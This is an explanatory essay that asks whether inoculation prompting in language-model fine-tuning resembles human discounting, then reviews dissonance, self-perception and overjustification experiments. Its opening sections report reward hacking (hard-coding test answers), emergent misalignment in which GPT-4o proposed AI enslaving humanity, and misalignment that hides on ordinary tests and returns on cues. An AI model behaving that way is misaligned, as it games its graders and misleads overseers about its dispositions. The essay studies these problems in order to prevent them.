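# Does Attributing Trained Behavior to an External Cause Stop a Model from Internalizing It?

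## What is being asked, and how training under an instruction works

Fine-tuning trains an already working language model further, often on a few thousand examples of how it should answer. These examples can also teach behavior the developers don't want. Solutions to coding problems may include code that cheats on the tests, and correct answers may also flatter the user. In October 2025, two research groups described a simple way to teach a model the wanted behavior in such data without the unwanted behavior. They explicitly asked for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and removed the request after training. The trained models then showed much less of that behavior. Social psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who are less likely to infer their own beliefs or preferences from something they did if they had an obvious outside reason for doing it, such as pay or an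 order. It is unclear how similar the two effects are, and the answer affects how much developers can trust the method.

The simplest demonstration comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model rewrite correct solutions to short arithmetic word problems in Spanish, entirely in capitals, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results. When they gave the fine-tuned model unrelated chat requests, it also answered in Spanish and in capitals. They trained a second copy on the same answers but began every example with the line "You always speak in Spanish." Tested without that line, this copy almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. A third copy, trained with a line asking for capitals instead, kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. Neither copy had seen a training answer that used one without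 the other.

The separation was not complete. In GPT-4.1 the Spanish line also weakened the learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The copy trained under a Spanish line answered in English capitals 35% of the time when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and 75% of the time when the prompt also included "Be concise.", which mentions neither language nor capitals. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran the experiment and found that the fixed line suppressed both habits, including the wanted one. When they varied the wording of the line across the training examples, the wanted habit came back, and so did some of the unwanted one. They made only one training run per condition, so the rerun does not overturn the original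 result, but it does show that a clean separation depends on the set-up.

### Training terms and the recipe

The added line was in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role and manner. The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make a supplied answer more probable after a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. An instruction therefore has an extra role in reinforcement learning because it can change which answers the model produces, whereas the answers in supervised fine-tuning stay the same with or without it.

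Developers mostly want the technique for two more serious problems. One is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a model asked to write a working function may copy the expected results from the tests and return them without computing anything.

The other is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes and found troubling behavior far outside coding. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers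 to those questions. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. In the Spanish case, every training answer was visibly in Spanish, but here no training answer mentioned enslaving people, so the model generalized to an unwanted trait it never saw in training.

The technique itself, inoculation prompting, takes three steps.

1. The developers decide which behavior they do not want and write an instruction that asks for it or excuses it. For programs that cheat on tests, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example "hard-code the solution to pass the tests." They advise trying several candidates on the model before training and taking the one with the greatest elicitation strength, meaning the one that most reliably produces the behavior, though they add that this guide is noisy.
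2. They put the instruction in front of the training examples that show the behavior, leave the answers alone and fine-tune as usual. If only part of the data shows the behavior, only that part gets the instruction. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half Spanish and half French. Without any instruction the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half alone carried the Spanish line, the model reliably answered in French.
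3. They remove the instruction and test the model, or release it, with ordinary prompts.

According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting* (2025), the two groups found out late that they were studying the same idea and agreed to use the name Tan's group had proposed. Both worked only with supervised fine-tuning, and Wichers and colleagues note that developers must know the unwanted behavior in advance. Despite these limits, Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

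### What counts as internalization

Whether such training keeps a model from internalizing a behavior depends on what "internalizing" means. Psychologists first had to define it for people, and most still start from the distinction in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). People comply when they accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a punishment. They identify when they accept it to keep up a relationship that helps define who they are, such as membership in a group or likeness to someone they admire. They internalize when the new behavior fits values they already hold.

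Compliance, identification and internalization can look the same from the outside. Kelman wrote in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) that they differ mainly in when the behavior appears. Compliance lasts while the source of influence can observe the person, and identification lasts while the person has their relationship with that source in mind. Internalized behavior depends on neither and appears whenever the values behind it are relevant.

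Kelman designed his experiment around that difference. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and resources, another as attractive, another as credible, and a control speaker as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker only brought to mind, and one with neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new opinion only under surveillance. Those who had heard the attractive speaker also expressed it when reminded of the speaker, and those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it in all three conditions. Removing surveillance alone would not have distinguished the last two groups.

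Internalization has to have a weaker meaning for language models than for people, because there is no agreed way to establish that a model holds values, let alone that a behavior fits them. Here it means that a trained behavior has become the model's own disposition, and the sign of this is that the behavior appears when the external cause is absent. Researchers look for that sign in three places, and the results sometimes conflict.

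The most common test is to remove the training instruction, ask ordinary questions and count the bad answers. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly use eight open questions from Betley's group, such as how to make a quick buck, and have another model grade the replies. The rates depend on the cutoff score. Tan and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 50 out of 100 for alignment, while *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) uses a cutoff of 30. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

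A second measure is how often the behavior appears when researchers restore the training instruction or use a similar one. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice, each under the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% with the training line restored.

That jump alone proves little, since a model told to be evil may simply be obeying. Misalignment is stronger evidence when the prompt doesn't call for bad behavior. Tan and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Given the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", these models gave misaligned answers on unrelated topics in a small share of cases, while the original model gave none. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional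 misalignment* that even system prompts meaning the opposite of the training instruction could bring misalignment back.

These two measures can disagree because training can tie a behavior to whatever regularly accompanied it, and ordinary test questions contain none of those cues. Dubiński and colleagues also produced this gap without inoculation or any other special instruction, by mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of them when the prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that recalls code. So a model can do well on ordinary questions and still retain a good deal of bad behavior. A single test would have made identification look like internalization in Kelman's students, and in these models it makes a behavior look absent when it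 only needs a cue to appear.

Internal activity is the remaining measure. A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, before it produces the first word of a reply. Kwon and colleagues recorded this state at the end of the prompt and compared it with the average state that the inoculated training examples had produced. For a test prompt *t* their score is

a(*t*) = the average over questions *q* of cos( h(*q*, *t*), μ ),

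where h(*q*, *t*) is the state when question *q* follows prompt *t*, μ is the average training state, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The score tracked how strongly each prompt revived misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in one twice that size. Similarity between the texts of the prompts did worse, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a parallel test with capital letters, text similarity was no help at all and hidden states predicted the result almost perfectly.

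Internal activity can thus reveal a risk that the ordinary questions and the wording of a prompt would not. It is also the hardest measure to interpret. Kwon and colleagues found a correlation but did not alter the hidden states to test whether this changed the behavior, so a resemblance to the training state might accompany the behavior's return without causing it. A model may also come close to that state and still answer well.

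### The parallel with people, and where it may break

Psychologists use the term discounting for giving one possible cause less weight because another is known to be present. A person who has an external justification for an act, meaning an outside reason sufficient to explain it, has less reason to conclude "I did this because I am that way" and should be less inclined to repeat the act once the outside reason is gone. Inoculation prompting has the same setup and result. The training answers show a behavior, the prompt contains an instruction that would account for it, and when the instruction is removed, the model shows the behavior less often than it would have after training on the same answers alone.

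For people, the explanation depends on an inference they make about themselves. In fine-tuning, the instruction is text in the training data, and the algorithm computes how to change the weights so that the answer becomes more probable after that text. This calculation doesn't require a judgment about motives, and no one has yet shown that the model makes one. Models can sometimes describe tendencies that training has given them. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with a hidden trigger agreed that their behavior depended on an unusual feature of the user's message. But those models were describing their behavior after training, which does not show that they judged why they were acting that way during training.

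Another difference is that in supervised fine-tuning, someone else has usually written the answer, so the model has not performed the act. Reinforcement learning and supervised training on answers the model wrote itself are closer to the human case. Dubiński and colleagues found that after this kind of supervised training, cues brought back less misalignment, though still some.

The parallel with people is weakest in the wording of the instructions. An order or a payment is a cause outside the person, but "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is a claim about character, and a person who accepted it would have more reason to see a bad act as their own. Yet Tan and colleagues found that this instruction substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three data sets. If discounting occurs in models, it does not require a cause that is external in the sense that matters for people.

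Researchers have offered three compatible accounts of what happens instead of, or alongside, internalization. The first, which is closest to the human parallel, is that the prompt already explains the bad answers, so they no longer count as evidence of a general trait. The second is that the instruction already elicits the behavior before training, which leaves the model little to learn from the examples. The third, and least reassuring, is that the model learns the behavior but ties it to the prompt, which Riché and Warncke call conditionalization.

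## When an outside reason keeps people from adopting an attitude

The first of these accounts is based on reasoning from experiments on people. Researchers typically get people to act against their opinions or wishes, vary the strength of their outside reason for doing so, and then measure their opinions. In the classic studies, people with a weak reason shifted their opinions toward what they had done, which psychologists call insufficient justification, while people with a strong reason changed their opinions little. Most of these studies were small, and when 39 laboratories tried to reproduce one version of the effect, its central prediction failed.

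### One dollar, twenty dollars and a forbidden toy

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of deliberately dull work. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said that a paid helper told some students beforehand that the tasks were fun. In two of the three groups, he added that the helper could not come that day and offered to hire the student instead, for one dollar in one group and twenty in the other. These students then told a young woman in the waiting room, who secretly worked for the experimenters, that they had enjoyed the tasks. The third group, the control, skipped the job offer and the conversation with the woman.

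Afterwards an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the twenty-dollar group and +1.35 in the one-dollar group. The one-dollar average was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. So the students paid twenty dollars rated the tasks about as they would have if they had never praised them to anyone. In fine-tuning, the control group roughly corresponds to the original model, the one-dollar group to a model trained on bad answers alone, and the twenty-dollar group to a model trained on the same answers under an instruction.

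Festinger had predicted this from his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two thoughts that do not fit together and try to bring them into line. A student who found the work dull and called it fun has two such thoughts. Let D stand for the combined weight of everything he knows that conflicts with his statement, and C for the weight of everything that supports his having made it, such as the pay. The total dissonance is then a function of

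D / (D + C).

A larger payment increases C and so lowers the ratio. The student can't take back what he said, but he can decide that the tasks were not so bad, which lowers D. Opinions should therefore change most when the payment is just large enough to get the person to comply. Nobody can measure D and C directly, so the formula can be used to rank situations but not to predict how far an opinion will move.

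Festinger and Carlsmith recorded the conversations to check whether the one-dollar students had argued harder and so talked themselves into enjoying the task. Two raters who did not know the groups scored the recordings, and the twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including persuasiveness. The students' willingness to take part in a similar experiment followed the same pattern as their enjoyment, but those differences fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

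The same logic should apply to threats. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963), 22 preschool children, about four years old, ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second favorite on a table, said not to play with it and left for ten minutes. He threatened either to be annoyed if the child played with it (the mild threat) or to be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back (the severe threat). Afterward, he had the child rank the toys again. Each child received both threats, on average 45 days apart, and no child played with the forbidden toy under either.

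| Condition | Toy rose in the ranking | No change | Toy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Aronson and Carlsmith added the last condition because they were puzzled that the toy had become more attractive after a severe threat, as the second row shows. The toy also became more attractive when the experimenter simply took it with him, perhaps because he had drawn attention to it or because the children had tired of the other four. The severe threat therefore left the children's preferences where they would have gone anyway, much as the twenty dollars did, while the mild threat made them like the toy less. The children under severe threat had done what the adult wanted, but a strong outside reason kept them from adopting the matching attitude. An outside reason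 can thus interfere with wanted attitudes as well as unwanted ones.

It is less certain whether the change lasted. About 45 days later, the experimenter asked the children to rank the toys again. Five of the 11 who had received the mild threat first ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had received the severe threat first. With so few children, the difference was not significant.

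Jonathan Freedman's *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) took up this question by looking at what children did, whereas Aronson and Carlsmith had asked what they preferred. Children resisted a very desirable toy under a high or a low threat, and several weeks later they had a second chance to play with it, with no threat. The effect lasted. Children who had resisted under the low threat were less likely to play with the toy the second time than those who had resisted under the high threat. This is the classic study closest to the usual test of a fine-tuned model, which also removes the outside cause and looks at the behavior.

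### Discomfort or inference

In 1967 Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that, unlike Festinger's, doesn't depend on an unpleasant feeling, and in 1972 he developed it into a general theory of self-perception. Bem argued that people often have no direct access to their attitudes and work them out as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. Twenty dollars is an obvious reason to praise a task, but someone who praises it for one dollar probably liked it, and that person can draw the same conclusion. The theory also fits the forbidden toy experiment, since a child who leaves a toy alone for no strong reason may conclude that it isn't much fun.

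Bem supported the argument by describing the one-dollar and twenty-dollar situations to outsiders and asking them to estimate the student's attitude. Their estimates followed the pattern of the real ratings, although the outsiders had told no lie and had nothing to feel uneasy about. Critics objected that a real participant, unlike an outsider, remembers what he thought beforehand. Bem and Keith McConnell answered with a study in 1970. They asked students who had just written an essay against their own view to recall their earlier opinion, and the students tended to report one close to their new opinion.

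Both theories predict the same ratings, so researchers needed a test in which the unpleasant feeling itself made a difference. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper devised one in 1974. Students took a pill that contained no active drug, supposedly for a memory experiment. The experimenters told some that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no noticeable effect. The students then wrote an essay in favor of banning certain speakers from campus, a policy they opposed. Some were first reminded that they were free to refuse, and others had no choice.

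Among students who expected no effect from the pill, those with a choice shifted further toward the ban than those without. This difference disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Zanna and Cooper reasoned that writing the essay had made the students with a choice uneasy. If they could blame the pill for their unease, they didn't need to relieve it by changing their opinion. If they felt uneasy even though the pill was supposed to calm them, the essay must have bothered them a great deal. Self-perception theory has difficulty with this result, because whether a pill causes tension has no bearing on why someone wrote an essay. The groups were small, however, with 70 participants in seven conditions, or ten in each (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024, *When Replication Fails*).

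The pill experiment comes closest of all the human experiments to stating an outside cause explicitly, as an inoculation prompt does. The stated cause was also false, since the pill did nothing, but believing in its effect was enough to keep people from shifting their attitudes. Developers who put an instruction in front of existing training answers are likewise adding a cause that did not produce them. But the pill explained a feeling, whereas an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" explains a behavior. If people stop shifting only because they have explained away an unpleasant feeling, the result gives no reason to expect the same of a model unless something in training plays the role of that feeling. Bem's theory is easier to apply to models because it requires only an inference from behavior and circumstances.

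Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested in 1977 that each theory was right about a different kind of act. They had students write in support of a position somewhat more extreme than their own, either one they still found acceptable or one they rejected. Some of those with a free choice could blame any tension on the small booth they sat in. This removed the attitude shift among students defending a position they rejected, as the pill had done, but made no difference among those defending one they could accept. On their account, discomfort changes people's attitudes when they act against their beliefs, and self-perception does so when they go only a little beyond them. The evidence was again thin, with 48 participants in six conditions by Sleegers and colleagues' count. The proposal has remained influential partly because it also covers cases where people are paid for an activity they already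 enjoy and have little to feel uneasy about.

### What makes an outside reason effective

An outside reason keeps people from adopting an attitude only if it is more than barely enough to make them act. One dollar was enough to get most students to mislead a stranger, and the experimenter's annoyance was enough to keep every child away from the toy, yet these were the conditions in which attitudes changed. A weak reason can get someone to act without being enough to explain the act afterwards. Differences in who complies make this harder to study. Festinger and Carlsmith describe a 1953 experiment by Kelman, who five years later distinguished compliance from internalization. He found less change of opinion after a large reward than after a smaller one, but more people had complied for the larger reward, so the groups he compared were no longer alike.

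Mark Lepper, Mark Zanna and Robert Abelson reported in 1970 that the timing of an outside reason also matters. They gave children under a mild threat an additional reason for leaving the toy alone. Hearing it before the waiting period kept children from coming to like the toy less. Children who heard it afterwards already liked the toy less, and they did not change their minds. A reason given after the act therefore does not seem to undo an attitude that the act has already produced.

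Knowing the reason may not be enough if a person isn't thinking about it. In another forbidden-toy experiment, published in 1973, Zanna, Lepper and Abelson put a sticker on the toy as a reminder of the threat. An interruption during the waiting period drew some children's attention to the sticker, which widened the difference between the effects of the mild and severe threats. The toy kept more of its appeal when children were thinking about a severe threat, while thinking about a mild one apparently made them notice how little reason they had to obey.

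Dissonance researchers came to regard a sense of choice as essential. Some early experiments found that people who were paid more changed their opinions less, while others, including one by Milton Rosenberg, found that they changed them more. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones offered a resolution in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967). In their first experiment, a larger payment produced less change among people who felt free to refuse and more change among people whose freedom had been restricted. They suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had committed participants before they knew what was on offer. They got his result when they repeated the procedure closely, and the opposite pattern when they made refusal a real option.

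These experiments had about ten people per condition, but their results don't fit a simple rule that outside reasons keep people from adopting an attitude. For someone who can't refuse, the order to act is already an outside reason, and adding a large payment seems to work like an ordinary reward, making the position more attractive. Fine-tuning is more like this situation than the one where people can refuse, because nobody asks a model whether it wants to produce the training answers.

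Some researchers added that the act must have an unwelcome consequence that the person could have foreseen. In the original experiment, the woman in the waiting room accepted everything the student told her. In 1970, Cooper and Stephen Worchel repeated the experiment but varied whether the listener appeared to believe the student. Students given a small reward came to like the dull tasks only if the listener did. In 1984, Cooper and Fazio made responsibility for foreseeable harm the center of a revised theory. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues disputed it in 1996. In their experiments, people wrote a false statement and threw it away, so it could mislead nobody, but their attitudes still changed. Two of those experiments had only 20 and 22 participants, so the question remains open.

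### When people shift despite an outside reason

Even a strong outside reason may not keep people from adopting an attitude if they come up with the arguments for it themselves. Before the dissonance experiments, Irving Janis and Bert King had found that people who improvised a speech for a position they disagreed with moved further toward it than people who listened to a speech or read a prepared one aloud. Janis and King thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by thinking of new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith's recordings made this an unlikely explanation of their result, but did not rule it out in other cases.

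Edward Jones, Frederick Rhodewalt, Steven Berglas and James Skelton separated the two processes in 1981. They asked students to present themselves in an interview either more or less favorably than usual. Some students made up their own answers and others used answers supplied to them. The experimenters also varied whether students felt free to decline. Self-esteem rose after flattering interviews among students who had made up their own answers, whether or not they had felt free to decline. It fell after unflattering interviews among students who had felt free to decline, regardless of who had supplied the answers.

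Dissonance theory predicts the second result, but the first has a different explanation. Students who invent flattering answers search their memories for support, and what they find remains easy to recall when they later judge themselves. If they were instructed to give those answers, they can attribute the search to the instruction, but they still remember what they found. An outside reason should therefore protect well against the thought "I must have meant it, since I chose to do it" but poorly against the arguments and memories the person brought to mind in the process.

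### The 2024 replication

As experimenters moved from varying payment to varying choice, writing an essay became the standard task. Students write in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, and the experimenter either stresses that they are free to refuse or simply tells them to write. Students who are told to write have an outside reason for doing so, so their opinions should change less. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the design and analysis before data collection began.

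The new study is based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten students per condition and found an enormous effect (*d* = 2.40, with the group averages 2.4 standard deviations apart). Estimates that combine many such studies are lower but still substantial, at 0.51 and 0.81. The new study had three groups. Two of them spent up to five minutes writing arguments for an unpopular policy (higher fees, in nearly every laboratory) and believed that a university committee would read them. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin. Students in the other were told that taking part was entirely up to them, then agreed aloud and signed a form. The third group was given the same choice but proposed other topics for the committee to look into.

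| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Proposed other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The instruction clearly affected how free the students felt, but it made no difference to their opinions. The effect of choice on support for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely under these conditions. The effect size did not vary significantly between laboratories, several of which had found the predicted effect in their own earlier work.

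Dropping students who had refused or ignored the task did not change the overall result. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people from the start. Vaidis and colleagues consider this risky because people with the firmest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Festinger and Carlsmith left out seven of the 27 students in their one-dollar group, including two who had told the woman that the work was boring, and four of the 24 in their twenty-dollar group.

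Students who argued for the policy did support it more than those who wrote about other topics, by 0.26 standard deviations, although they remained strongly opposed. Vaidis and colleagues consider three explanations. One is a version of dissonance theory that requires inconsistency but not choice. It is supported by the fact that both groups that argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the students who wrote about other topics. But within the group that was free to refuse, students who reported more discomfort were less favorable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if people changed their opinions to relieve discomfort. This relation is hard to interpret either way, because students were asked about their feelings after their opinions.

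The other two explanations are self-perception and self-persuasion. Vaidis and colleagues think the discomfort is evidence against self-perception, but its presence doesn't show that it caused the shift. The missing effect of choice is a greater problem for self-perception, because a student told to argue for higher fees has a plain outside explanation and should infer less from the act than a student who agreed freely. Of the three explanations, only self-persuasion gives choice no role. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing, whoever told them to start. The result therefore resembles the exceptions more than the rule, and it weakens both the discounting idea and the classic form of dissonance theory.

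Dissonance researchers replied that the experiment had not really taken away the students' choice. In a commentary on the replication, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case the study compared two groups that both felt they had a choice. Sleegers and colleagues, responding for the replication team, reviewed earlier studies and agreed that this rating was unusually high. But they also found nine studies in which the no-choice group had reported even more freedom and the researchers had still interpreted their results as support for the theory. Researchers have never agreed on whether attitude change rises steadily with felt choice or begins at some threshold, so it is unclear how low the rating would have to be to rule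 out dissonance.

*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer and colleagues, 2024) takes up the same point by reanalyzing the data according to how much choice students said they had, rather than what the experimenter had told them. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom became more favorable to it. The original theory predicts this, but the laboratories did not assign how free students felt. Sleegers and colleagues note that a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pressured to write and refuse to change their mind, which would produce the same pattern without dissonance. Among students who wrote about other topics, the relation was reversed, which the theory does not explain.

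Other objections concerned the procedure. The Harmon-Joneses suggested that the essays were too long, that a filler task at the start had made the topic seem less important, and that students may have blamed their unease on the pandemic, as Zanna and Cooper's students had blamed the pill. Sleegers and colleagues answered that blaming the pandemic should also have removed the effect of writing the essay. That answer works only if dissonance caused that effect, because an effect of self-persuasion would have survived. On the filler task, they argued more convincingly that if a short task beforehand is enough to remove the dissonance effect, the effect can't play much of a role in ordinary life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else. A preprint, *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, criticizes the report for not mentioning a pilot of the experiment. The team had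 pretested possible essay topics, but that doesn't test whether the procedure produces dissonance.

Sleegers and colleagues agree that their result does not refute dissonance theory, since they tested only one procedure. They did not vary payment, threats, the timing of a reason or what people believed about a pill, so their result neither confirms nor overturns the experiments that did. The quality of the older work is also a concern. They collected 104 earlier studies that used an essay and varied choice, and the median number of participants per condition was 13.5. None of these studies had registered its analysis in advance. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 people per condition, and the largest of the studies had 70. The collection excludes the dollar and toy experiments because they involved no essays, but with 20 students per group and 22 children,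 they were no better protected against chance results.

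## When rewards weaken an interest people already have

Festinger and Carlsmith's students did not enjoy working with spools and pegs to begin with. Around 1970, psychologists began to ask how an outside reason affects an activity that people already enjoy. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts that behaviorists, who explained actions by the rewards that followed them, could not account for play and exploration, which seem to need no outside reward. Psychologists call the interest or enjoyment behind such activities intrinsic motivation. They found that an expected reward can weaken it, and named this the overjustification effect. The evidence for this effect is more consistent than the evidence for the effect of choice on essay writers, but researchers have argued for decades about how widely overjustification applies.

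### The Good Player Award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known demonstration in 1973. They put felt-tip pens and paper in nursery school classrooms, watched from behind a one-way mirror and selected the children who drew most. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a 2013 review, they selected about half of the children.

Each child then drew for an adult in a separate room for six minutes. Before starting, children in one group saw a "Good Player Award", a card with a gold star and a red ribbon, and agreed to draw in order to win one. A second group received the same award afterwards as a surprise. The rest neither expected nor received an award. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, nobody mentioned awards, and hidden observers recorded how much of their free play the children spent drawing.

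| Group | Children | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the award | 18 | 8.6% |
| Received the award as a surprise | 18 | 18.1% |
| No award | 15 | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for the award now drew about half as much as the others, and less than they had before the experiment. Only these children had drawn in order to get the ribbon. Receiving it can't be the reason they drew less, because the children who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. The pictures drawn for the award were also worse. Judges who did not know the groups rated their quality 2.2 out of 5, against 2.9 and 2.7 for the other two groups.

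Edward Deci had reported a similar pattern in adults two years earlier, in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In the first of three experiments, 24 students worked on block puzzles in three sessions. Half earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and the other half were never paid. In the middle of each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing. The paid group spent an average of 248 seconds of this break on the puzzles in the first session, 314 in the second and 199 in the third, after the pay had stopped. The unpaid group averaged 214, 206 and 242 seconds.

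From the first session to the last, the paid group's time fell by 50 seconds and the unpaid group's rose by 28. The combined difference of 77.6 seconds missed the usual threshold for significance, and more than a third of it came from the unpaid group's gain. Deci himself wrote only that motivation "tended to decrease", so Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* overstates the result when it reports a significant drop. Deci's second experiment, in which students wrote headlines for a college newspaper, had eight participants. In the third, he replaced the money with praise, and motivation tended to rise.

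### What the effect requires

Michael Ross showed in 1975 that a promised reward weakens a child's interest in an activity more when the child is thinking about the reward. Preschool children played a drum for a prize. Some were told that the prize was under a box in front of them, while for others it was out of sight. Only the children with the box in view later lost interest in the drum. In a second experiment, Ross asked some children to think about the reward as they played and others to think about snow. Thinking about the reward reduced children's later interest, while those who thought about snow stayed interested. The sticker that reminded children of a threat in the forbidden-toy experiment worked in much the same way.

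Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005) describe the harmful rewards as "functionally superfluous, but salient and contingent". "Superfluous" means that the person would have done the activity anyway, so they must already be interested in it. In 1979, Vonnie McLoyd offered children a reward for a less interesting task, and their interest went up. "Contingent" means that the person has to do the task to get the reward. A payment just for turning up causes no clear harm. The reward must also be tangible, such as money or a prize, and the person must expect it while doing the task.

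Praise usually strengthens people's interest, but it differs from a prize in several ways. It is generally unexpected, costs nothing and tells people that they are good at something. Comparing the two therefore does not show which of these differences protects people's interest. The answer depends on why rewards weaken interest.

### The dispute over the meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into average effects. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) counts nine on whether rewards weaken an interest people already have, and the two most influential reached opposite conclusions.

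In a 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 experiments, Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that rewards generally leave intrinsic motivation intact or raise it. They accepted one exception, a tangible reward promised in advance regardless of how well the person does. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they argued that even this effect was minor. Students who had received such a reward would like their schoolwork as much as other students did, but might spend slightly less time on it in a free period. Teachers could avoid that drop by rewarding students for solving problems, finishing work or reaching a set standard.

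Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covered 128 studies and found that almost every kind of expected, tangible reward weakened people's interest. The table compares their averages with those from *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), a meta-analysis of 142 laboratory experiments. Each figure is the difference in interest between rewarded and unrewarded people, in standard deviations, measured by what they chose to do after the rewards stopped.

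| Type of reward | Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Unexpected reward | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Reward not tied to the task | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Reward for finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |

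The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Cameron and Pierce found harm only from rewards given regardless of performance, a category that contains most of what Deci's group calls rewards for working on the task. Deci's group found harm there too, and both sides found that praise helps and surprise rewards are harmless. They disagree about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well, and much of that disagreement comes from how they sorted the experiments.

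Cameron and Pierce made this objection to a 1995 meta-analysis of 50 studies by Shu-Hua Tang and Vernon Hall, which reported harm from rewards for good performance. Cameron and Pierce argued that six of the seven studies Tang and Hall placed in that category had, by Deci and Ryan's own definitions, rewarded people for doing the task, regardless of how well they did it. They found ten studies that did fit the definition, and these showed no overall harm.

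Deci's group in turn accused Cameron and Pierce of misclassifying studies, using unsuitable comparison groups and setting aside extreme results as outliers instead of looking for their cause. The group also objected that Cameron and Pierce had averaged interesting tasks with dull ones. This objection is the most persuasive, because a reward can't weaken an interest that people never had, so including dull tasks pulls the average effect toward zero.

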